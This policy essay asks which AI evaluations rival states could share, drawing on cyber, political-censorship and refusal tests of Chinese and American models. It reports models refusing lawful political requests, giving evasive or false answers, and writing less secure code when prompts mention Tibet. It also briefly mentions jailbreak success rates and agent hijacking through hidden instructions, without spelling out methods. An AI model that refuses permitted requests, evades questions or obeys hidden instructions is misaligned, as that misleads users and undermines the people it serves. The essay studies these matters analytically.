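Governments with very different politics have said they want to prevent the same harms from AI, for example in the September 2026 statement on controlling frontier models. Such governments also cooperate through the advisory panel for the report by Bengio and colleagues. The panel gives only technical feedback, and its published list of nominating governments includes China, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

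The 2026 edition of that report concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. A narrower subject probably makes it easier for such a group to work together, but it can't have been essential, because about 30 countries had also nominated advisers for the broader edition.

States have less of a common interest in preventing hacking than in preventing epidemics, because governments hack too. China and the United States would both like criminals to get less help from AI, but each might welcome a model that helps its own spies.

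People also get political answers from AI models built in other countries. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes how DeepSeek answered the agency's questions about Estonia. The answers were fairly neutral about the restoration of independence in 1991 and became more ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. In 2023 a Chinese ambassador said that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. DeepSeek avoided questions about this remark in both Chinese and English, often replying that it could not answer.

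For Estonia, a former Soviet republic, such answers are a spillover from Chinese content rules. But a spillover favours a common rule only if states agree on whether it is good or bad. In the model by Alesina and colleagues, every member benefits from its neighbours' spending, though some value it more than others. An evasive answer about Estonia's legal status may suit the Chinese government and harm Estonia, so each has a reason to want its own rule to apply abroad. The first premise is therefore correct about crime, but a cross-border effect does not by itself make agreement easier.

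### Measuring a skill

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They gave it access to a simulated company network of about 20 computers and told it to attack. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This measurement requires no agreement about what is good, because British and Chinese officials can agree that step 17 comes after step 16.

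Deciding what the measurement means for real networks takes more judgment, because the simulated company had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The choice of tests also affects the result. CAISI (2026) estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

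Small details can also change a score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by the developer, and the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the same model scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in its joint assessment with the British institute. Two laboratories could investigate such differences by comparing their settings, without discussing politics.

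Testing whether a model refuses to help is different, because the testers must decide whom the model should help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks and gave each an obviously malicious or unauthorized purpose, because defenders also need to do many of the same tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. In a separate test, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

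CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request is not openly malicious. A company that checks its customers' defences might consider this help useful. The second premise therefore holds for whether a model can break into a network, but much less for whether it should explain how.

### One method and two pass marks

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, like the Network's multilingual exercise, has no pass mark. If Britain later adopted a limit, such as a maximum of 20 steps in the simulated attack, the United States could still use the results without adopting that limit.

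One state can use another's count of the steps because the testers did not also have to decide how many were too many. In a test of political answers, the grading rule may already include part of the judgment about what is acceptable. If it does, whether a state can use another's results depends on how the testers defined a bad answer.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese political narratives

A safety institute has tested models for political content. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, with four from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. Most of it covered ability, cost and security, but one part measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

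Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a set of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. CAISI compared the models' answers with narratives it attributed to the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models.

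That ratio doesn't show how common such answers were, since a model that repeats 4 narratives in 100 and one that repeats 80 can both repeat four times as many as a rival. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, is more informative. CAISI calculated the percentage of party talking points that each answer agreed with, then averaged across questions. In November 2025 the average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had expanded the set of questions. On the new set, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese.

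CAISI describes a high score as evidence of censorship. Censorship is a likely cause, but a model could also pick up the party's views from Chinese text in its training data.

Chinese and American graders could often agree on whether an answer repeats a particular talking point, and Beijing could even use the percentage of answers that do, with the opposite pass mark. But the graders would not agree that the talking point is "inaccurate and misleading". If a model answered the question about 4 June by saying that the army had restored order, both graders could record that it gave the official account, but they would still disagree about whether the account was honest.

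CAISI's security results raise this problem much less. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A Chinese regulator worried about fraud could learn from these results regardless of its view of the political test.

### How the set-up changes a political score

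The viewpoint of a newer test is more explicit. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, scored the "pro-China lean" of Chinese, American and other models from −1 to +1, based on their answers to hundreds of questions. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Someone who rejects that perspective can still understand what the score measures.

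The scores depended heavily on how the test was set up. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for Chinese models. Answers were generally less favourable to China when the model was told that a US company was using it. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

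Another choice is how to score refusals. The published chart lets readers count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. The choice matters most for DeepSeek's latest model, which often refuses political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse them, but many endorse official positions.

These models vary in how restrictive they are. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights. A CBS News report from the same month, *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI* (2026), describes another Chinese model, Qwen, as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". A government that tested only one of these models, or tested in only one language, could get a misleading impression of Chinese AI.

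Institutes that disagree about history could still agree on a test's languages, answer format and treatment of refusals, so much of a political test is as easy to share as a test of hacking skills. The grading rule is the hard part, though only some grading rules are hard to share.

CAISI's later work weakly supports the original claim. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute covered only hacking, which might suggest that allies prefer to leave politics out. But CAISI's own assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reported no political test either, so its priorities may have changed. The political score could still become important because NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate AI for federal purchases, which require neutrality.

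### What a common political rule would cost

The fourth premise is strongest for China. The Chinese government has spent decades suppressing an account of its own violence, so it cannot easily approve a chatbot that repeats that account to anyone who asks. If it did, it would lose control over the subject, and citizens might wonder why it had banned the same words elsewhere. Saving developers the cost of a second version is a small benefit compared with these risks.

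Democracies also have reasons to refuse a common rule. Haggart's *Global platform governance* describes the regulation of online speech as a contest over who makes the rules and what they will be. It applies the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that a country can have at most two of three things: very deep globalization, democracy and national self-determination. A single worldwide rule for AI answers to political questions would be a form of deep globalization. Voters in each country would have to give up the power to change it, or some world body would need democratic authority over all of them.

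The difficulty of sharing political standards does not depend on how much of a model's output is political. Ozerov found that in routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Only a few words are involved, but both Beijing and Taipei would consider them important.

Some value requirements are less firmly rooted, however. The American rule on ideological neutrality comes from an executive order, which the next president can revoke. The European Union's commitments to fundamental rights are in its treaties and its Charter, so a government there would find them much harder to trade away. How hard a requirement is to give up therefore has to be estimated for each state and each rule.

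### Disagreements about safety itself

The most serious objection to the claim is that safety also depends on values. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help a criminal, but they can't determine how much of that help a society should tolerate so that other people can use the same answers for legitimate purposes.

In biology, for example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. CAISI treated this as weaker protection, but a country with few specialists might accept more risk so that its doctors and vaccine researchers could get such answers. The test results would not settle this disagreement, especially since CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct.

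States also divide risks into different categories. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares the EU's tiers of risk with the American and British reliance on separate regulators for each sector and with China's central directives. Even a single set of categories can be hard to apply. The paper cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe of more than 100 AI systems, which classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk under the EU's approach, but could not determine whether the remaining 40 percent were high-risk.

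People also disagree about what counts as harm, as the Canadian graders found with copyright. Governments have not agreed to keep politics out of safety, either. China's national standard puts political content under the same heading as other risks, and CAISI wrote that the censorship of DeepSeek's answers may pose a risk to American national security. Estonia's intelligence service also examined DeepSeek's answers as a security matter. If three governments with such different politics all treat political answers as a security question, the label "safety test" is a poor guide to whether they could share a test.

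Defenders of the claim can reply that many disagreements about safety are matters of degree, which a developer can resolve by meeting the stricter state's pass mark, whereas the two sides want opposite answers to questions about 4 June. This reply is convincing for tests of open requests for help with crime. It is weaker when states disagree about who is a criminal. One country may treat an activist who wants to get around a government's internet filter as a legitimate user while another treats the same person as an intruder, so no pass mark would satisfy both.

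### Why rivals may refuse to share a test

States may also agree on how to measure a danger but refuse to share the test. CAISI keeps several of its tests private, including one in which attackers try to take over an agent with instructions hidden in emails and documents. A foreign institute therefore cannot check CAISI's results on these tests by running them itself.

Access to the models is equally sensitive. For the hacking tests of American models, the evaluators used versions with external safeguards turned off, so that refusals would not hide the models' full ability. A Chinese institute is unlikely to get such versions. The reported American request to withhold new models from Britain's institute suggests that even an ally cannot be sure of access. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are easier for foreigners to test because their developers offer the weights for download.

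In the example with states A and B, sharing the test procedure gained A 3 units and B 2. Suppose each state also loses 4 units because the other learns what it tests for and what its models can do. A is then 1 unit worse off and B 2, so they refuse to share a procedure on which they almost agree.

The American government is open about its rivalry with China. CAISI tested DeepSeek because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the change will not persuade Chinese officials that it is impartial.

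However, CAISI's results have not all favoured American companies. In 2025, it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost, but by May 2026 it had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available hijacking attack in its test. Publishing results unfavourable to its own country's companies is some evidence that a tester measures honestly, although a rival government may still prefer to run its own tests.

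### Agreement on sexual images

Some moral rules have spread through very different legal systems. One example is the EU's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

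In 2025, Britain made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. South Korea's 2024 law goes further by punishing people who possess or watch sexual deepfakes. China's broader rule against pornography covers such images too. The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalize child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

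These laws have different targets. The European ban applies to AI systems, the American act to publishers and platforms, and the Korean law to viewers as well. But a model that never makes such images of real people or children is acceptable under all of them. Governments can also support a common rule for different reasons, and they give up little by accepting one, because no government's authority depends on allowing these images.

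These are arguably safety rules, because they protect identifiable victims. Bengio and colleagues include non-consensual intimate images among the misuses of AI and consider the harm well documented, though they note a lack of systematic data on how common it is. But people may be more willing to call a rule a safety rule once they agree that it prevents harm. States disagree about pornography made by consenting adults, which China prohibits and most Western countries allow. Because they dispute whether anyone needs protection, rules on it look like a question of values.

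Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because states can agree on a rule against it more easily than they can share a test for it. In many countries a tester who got a model to produce it would be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers check whether models can produce it, but other states may allow such testing on different terms or not at all.

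### A better dividing line

The claim is more accurate without the labels "safety" and "values". States can share a test when two conditions hold. Their preferences must be close enough that the savings from a common approach outweigh its drawbacks, including any risk from showing it to a rival. Testers must also be able to record what a model does without judging whether the behavior was right. If only the second condition holds, states can still share the record and set opposite standards for passing.

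| What the test examines | Distance between states' preferences | Can testers separate method from verdict? | What states could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to attack a simulated network | Small, but rivals fear exposure | Yes, by counting steps | Procedure and results, mainly among allies |
| Willingness to explain an intrusion | Small for open crime, larger for activists | Partly, because graders must judge the user's purpose | Questions, transcripts and a grading rule for clear cases |
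| Sexual images of real people without consent | Small | Mostly, though graders must decide who consented | The core rule and much of the test |
| Agreement with Chinese official positions | Large | Yes, by comparing answers with a list | Scores, with opposite pass marks |
| Honesty of an account of 4 June 1989 | Large | No | Questions and transcripts |

The safety label is still a useful first guess, because preferences on hacking and fraud usually differ less between countries than preferences on political history. The label is wrong when a request that looks technical is political, as in the case of the activist and the filter.

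Before negotiating over a test, two governments could check whether its grading depends on political or moral standards. They could give the same hundred answers to graders from both countries and compare the marks. If the graders agreed on what each answer said but not on which ones should pass, the governments could share the test and set separate pass marks. If the graders could not agree on a description of the answers without using words such as "misleading" or "harmful", the governments would know that they disagreed about the grading rule itself.

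## What states and developers do when requirements cannot be reconciled

A developer may want to sell to two governments that disagree about the grading rule itself. It can build a separate version for each country or one version that meets the strictest rule. Governments can ask vendors what they changed for other states, or accept each other's test reports but grade the answers themselves. None of these four responses resolves the disagreement about 4 June 1989, and each burdens different people.

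### A separate version for each country

Besides using filters, instructions or further training, a developer can make a local version by having a local company's model answer some questions. Apple does this in China. Three people familiar with the matter said that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China (AsiaOne, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, 2026). *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the basic features run on Apple's models, while users can turn to Alibaba's Qwen inside Siri to ask about a photo or a document. China's internet regulator cleared the arrangement in July 2026, and Apple scheduled the public launch for December, about two years after the American one. The launch does not include the newest version of Siri.

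In Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*, the analyst Zhang Yi blames the delay on "compliance costs" rather than slow research. Apple had good reason to pay those costs because more than 110 million iPhones in China can run the features, but a small developer might not.

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, a company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. According to a single anonymous source who worked on the project, the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Retraining the whole model would cost too much, so OpenAI adjusts it through post-training. The global version remains available in the country, and OpenAI plans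 to tell users when a question triggers a legal restriction.

The project fits poorly with how OpenAI first presented such work. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes localized versions of ChatGPT as part of a campaign to promote democratic rather than authoritarian values. OpenAI's business with the emirate has since grown. Abu Dhabi signed agreements with the company on government services and education in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

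Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localization may change a model's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires an omission, the model must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. Under these rules, ChatGPT could decline to discuss 4 June in a country that bans the subject if it mentioned the legal restriction, but it could not present the official account as established fact. These promises cover services that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so a version for a government's own staff might fall outside them. The company's bans on helping with persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale manipulation apply to every deployment.

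Critics can object that companies building such versions carry out censorship for the state. They could stay out of the market instead. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all banned or restricted Chinese users. But those users then have only domestic chatbots or whatever they can reach through a virtual private network. A labelled local version would still help them write code or understand a medical report. A student who asked it about 4 June would learn only that a law prevents an answer, but that is at least more informative than an evasive reply.

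### How far a local change spreads

An operator can switch a filter on in one country and off in another, but the effects of training are harder to confine to one country, or even to the subject the developer had in mind. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, tests whether they spread to other subjects by using questions that have no obvious connection to China.

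In the test, four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin, on subjects from food to political opposition. Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant that any mention of China was relevant, and a 3 meant that the answer barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. For example, Kimi K2.5 began an answer about Australia's view of the international order with one sentence on Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

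On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 was as follows:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Questions about food, geography and education generally produced normal answers unless they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began its answer with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

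CEIAS attributes the pattern to Chinese regulation, but its test can't establish the cause. CEIAS ran each question only once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. Qwen's result is also a reason for caution, because the model mostly kept to the country it was asked about, except on questions about Taiwan, even though its developer is subject to the same rules as the others. So a developer can probably contain a restriction better than Kimi's and DeepSeek's developers did.

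Political restrictions may affect technical work. CEIAS describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. When the prompt included a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe security flaws rose by up to half. The cause is unknown, and a side effect of training is only one possibility. But a state that tested only the model's refusals could miss a security problem connected to another state's value requirement.

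### One version for the strictest rule

A developer can avoid separate versions by following the strictest rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because European Union rules often spread abroad this way without any treaty. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The state has a large market.
- Its officials are able to write and enforce detailed rules.
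- Its rules are stricter than other states' rules.
- The rules concern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one version than several.

For example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023. In 2018, by contrast, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the EU's new privacy law would not cover them. Separating user accounts by country is much cheaper than making two kinds of phone.

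A company will build a single version if a second one would cost more per year than the income it loses by giving the strictest version to customers who do not need it. For an online chatbot, a second version may cost little more than a filter and its tests, so even a small loss of customers makes it worthwhile. A second version costs more for a developer that publishes weights, because it would have to train and maintain a second set.

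This comparison assumes that one version can be legal everywhere. No state prohibits USB-C ports, so a phone that meets the European rule is also legal in Brazil. But there may be no answer about 4 June that both China and an American agency would accept, in which case neither rule is stricter.

A developer can still use a single version for ordinary sales, but American and European users then get an evasive answer because of a law they never voted on. Similarly, if the strictest state wants models to refuse all detailed help with the network question, people who defend networks lose a useful tool everywhere. A developer could reply that dissatisfied users are free to choose another model, but that is fair only if they can find out what the model leaves out.

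### Asking what a vendor changed for other governments

The American rules on federal purchases, in memorandum M-26-04, let agencies ask about this directly. An agency can ask a vendor for any modifications or configurations made to comply with a regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". It can also ask what training took place abroad and in which countries. Suppose that a developer adjusts its model until Chinese officials accept it, then offers the same weights to an American agency:

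1. The agency asks what the developer changed to comply with other governments' rules.
2. The developer describes the adjustments it made for the Chinese filing.
3. The agency considers whether they make the model less truthful or less neutral.
4. If they do, it can ask for a correction or choose another model.

A Chinese approval thus becomes evidence when an American agency buys the model. The approval doesn't disqualify the model, and an adjustment that only blocks instructions for fraud should cause no trouble. But the developer has to take the answer seriously, because OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment under the contract.

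Read literally, the question also covers friendly governments and American states. A developer that retrained a model to reduce bias under European or Colorado law would have to disclose this. It is less clear whether a separate local version counts. OMB wants such requests to focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles, so a company could argue that a filter it uses only in China has no bearing on the service it sells to the federal government.

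The inquiry has other gaps. Agencies don't have to make it, and a reseller may not know what the original developer did. The memorandum's requirements also don't apply to models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence, although OMB still wants agencies to check them before use. These models are the most likely to carry another state's restrictions in their weights.

Foreign governments may see it as hostile to ask developers what they changed to meet another state's requirements, and they could start asking the same question. Chinese officials, for example, could ask a developer what it changed to satisfy President Trump's order on "woke AI". A developer with approvals in ten countries might then have to explain what it did for each country to the other nine. Even so, disclosure is milder than a ban, and it lets the buyer decide whether a change matters.

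Disclosure covers only the changes a developer made knowingly. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. State media in the training data may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues cite research that found such material in training data and showed that it can make a model's answers more favourable to the institutions and leaders it promotes. If that is the cause, an American vendor could truthfully tell an agency that it had changed nothing for China, and the agency would not learn about the slant.

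### Shared test reports with separate verdicts

States can also share findings while each reaches its own verdict, as the American and European drug regulators do. Suppose State A restricts discussion of 4 June, while State B wants candour from the models its agencies buy. Both states oppose computer crime. The agreement below is invented for illustration.

| Clause | Breaking into a network | Beijing on 4 June 1989 |
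|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The shared weights, plus a short repeat test on each local version | Each local version separately |
| 2. Questions | 100 openly criminal requests and 100 ambiguous ones, which both states approve | 50 questions in two languages; each state writes half |
| 3. Procedure | Ten attempts per question, with filters on and then off | Ten attempts per question, with the settings that users get |
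| 4. Laboratories | Each state names one; the other may observe it and repeat a tenth of the test | The same |
| 5. Grading | The laboratory grades the openly criminal requests under a shared rule and sends transcripts of the rest | The laboratory records whether the answer refuses, mentions the army or mentions deaths, and does not judge its accuracy |
| 6. Pass marks | Each state sets its own | Each state sets its own, and the two may be opposites |
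| 7. Changes | The developer reports new weights, filters or instructions, and the laboratory tests again | The same |
| 8. Confidentiality | Dangerous transcripts go only to named officials | Neither state may punish laboratory staff for recording an answer |
| 9. Effect | Accepting a report does not approve the model | Accepting a report does not endorse the other state's rule |
| 10. Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Either state may end this part immediately and keep the other |

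If the model refused 960 of 1,000 openly criminal attempts, it would score 96 percent. State A might require 95 percent and State B 98 percent. The developer would have to improve the model for State B but would not have to pay for a second full test. The first clause includes repeat tests because a change meant for one subject can affect others.

When asked about 4 June, the version for State A might refuse in 490 of 500 attempts, and the version for State B might mention the deaths in 485. Each state would admit the version made for it and reject the other. The agreement would save the developer very little, since each version needs its own test. At most, the developer could have both tests done in its home state.

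The 4 June column also raises a moral problem. If State B's laboratory measured how reliably a model conceals a massacre, it would be doing quality control for State A's censors. State B could answer that the laboratory only records what the model does, and that the same transcripts document the censorship. That answer would be more convincing if the public could read the transcripts, which State A would be unlikely to allow. State A's officials might also object to putting the questions in writing. State B could reasonably sign only the part on network intrusion, where the shared report is most useful.

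### Models that carry one state's rules abroad

An agreement between two governments does not control what users in a third country download. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and companies and governments elsewhere build on such models. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues found in *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) that countries that want a national model either train one from scratch or adapt an existing one, such as Meta's Llama. A government that adapts a foreign model to gain independence may inherit restrictions it did not choose.

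The broadest comparison of refusals is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. With prompts in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10 percent (ChatGLM) to 60 percent (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

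Pan and Xu also checked whether training data could explain the gap. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results suggest deliberate restriction, though the study is observational and most of its models date from 2023.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues, which varied only the country in a request, used newer models. The requests were in English, and every political one concerned lawful, nonviolent activity. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The refusal rates were:

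| Developers | Request about China | About a foreign country | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

American developers' models therefore share the pattern in a weaker form. They might refuse because political organising can be dangerous for users in China, but the experiment did not test this. When Liu and colleagues repeated it with the Chinese models in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by about 42 points. However, the models deflected in 23 percent of political answers, compared with 2 percent in English, and an auditor who counted only refusals would miss these deflections.

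The experiment could not separate restrictions in the weights from filters in the developers' services. R1dacted, a study cited by CEIAS, separated the two for DeepSeek-R1 by running its weights locally, and found that the censorship remained. Further training can remove some of it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The retrained version helps only people who know it exists, and they have to trust Perplexity's political judgment instead.

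Chinese speakers outside China are especially exposed to Chinese censorship through AI models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found evidence of censorship bias in every model it evaluated, using a classifier that distinguishes sanitized Chinese text from other text with 91 percent accuracy. It warns that methods of control aimed at people in China now reach the diaspora. Even when both use the same model, a Chinese speaker in Toronto may get an account of 4 June closer to the Chinese government's than an English-speaking neighbour does.

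Western models also have political slants. In 2024 David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbot models, including American ones, France's Mistral and China's Qwen. Most gave answers that the tests classified as left of centre. The tests measured opinions rather than omissions, and Rozado did not conclude that the developers had intended the result. But a conservative government abroad could still see such a model as expressing someone else's politics, and might not care whether the slant came from a law or a company's habits.

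### Self-government and universal rights

All four responses assume that a state's approval matters even when outsiders dislike its conditions. The argument for this starts from a people's right to decide how its public life works. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights opens with the right of peoples to self-determination. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1980 that outsiders should normally presume that a government fits its people, even if it is not democratic, and leave any dispute about it to them. His exceptions were extreme cases, such as massacre and enslavement.

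This argument matters in practice for AI because American and Chinese developers and their governments would in effect decide what everyone else's chatbots say if outsiders could disregard any local condition they found objectionable. Estonia, for example, where OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT adapted to the school curriculum, has an interest in what its pupils learn from a foreign model.

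Supporters of universal rights doubt that China's restrictions on discussing 4 June reflect what its citizens want. Citizens can't vote out the officials who impose the restrictions, and the restrictions themselves make it hard to argue against them. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they agree. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on access to information only when they are lawful and necessary for aims such as public order or other people's rights. In 2011 the UN committee that monitors the covenant concluded that laws penalizing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with it. China has not ratified the covenant, but these supporters think people have these rights whether or not their government has accepted a treaty.

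Democracies also restrict speech about history. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly upheld convictions for it. But in 2015 the court found that Switzerland had violated free expression by convicting a Turkish politician who denied that the mass killing of Armenians was genocide. The German law would be weak evidence for a Chinese official arguing that every state protects its own version of the past, because Germans may discuss the Holocaust as much as they like, criticise the law and vote for a party that would repeal it. The German law also protects the memory of a state's victims, unlike the Chinese restriction, which protects a state that carried out killings.

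John Rawls took a position between these views in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal societies should tolerate a non-democratic society if it is peaceful, respects basic human rights, and has officials who listen to dissent and answer it seriously. A monarchy that wanted a chatbot to use the local dialect and respect religious custom could meet this standard. A government that forbids people to mention its killing of protesters would have great difficulty meeting it, because it refuses to hear dissent.

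Self-government is a fairly good reason not to override another state's rules inside its own territory, but a poor reason to buy products built to those rules, because the buyer's citizens govern themselves too. It also gives China no claim over the answers that Estonians receive about Estonia. The universal-rights view condemns the censorship of 4 June, but it doesn't follow that a developer should withdraw every useful service from Chinese users, who did not choose the rule.

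Foreign governments can also accept part of an approval and reject the rest. A European regulator that trusted the testers could use the results of China's required tests for discrimination and privacy violations and still refuse to recognize the rule on 4 June.
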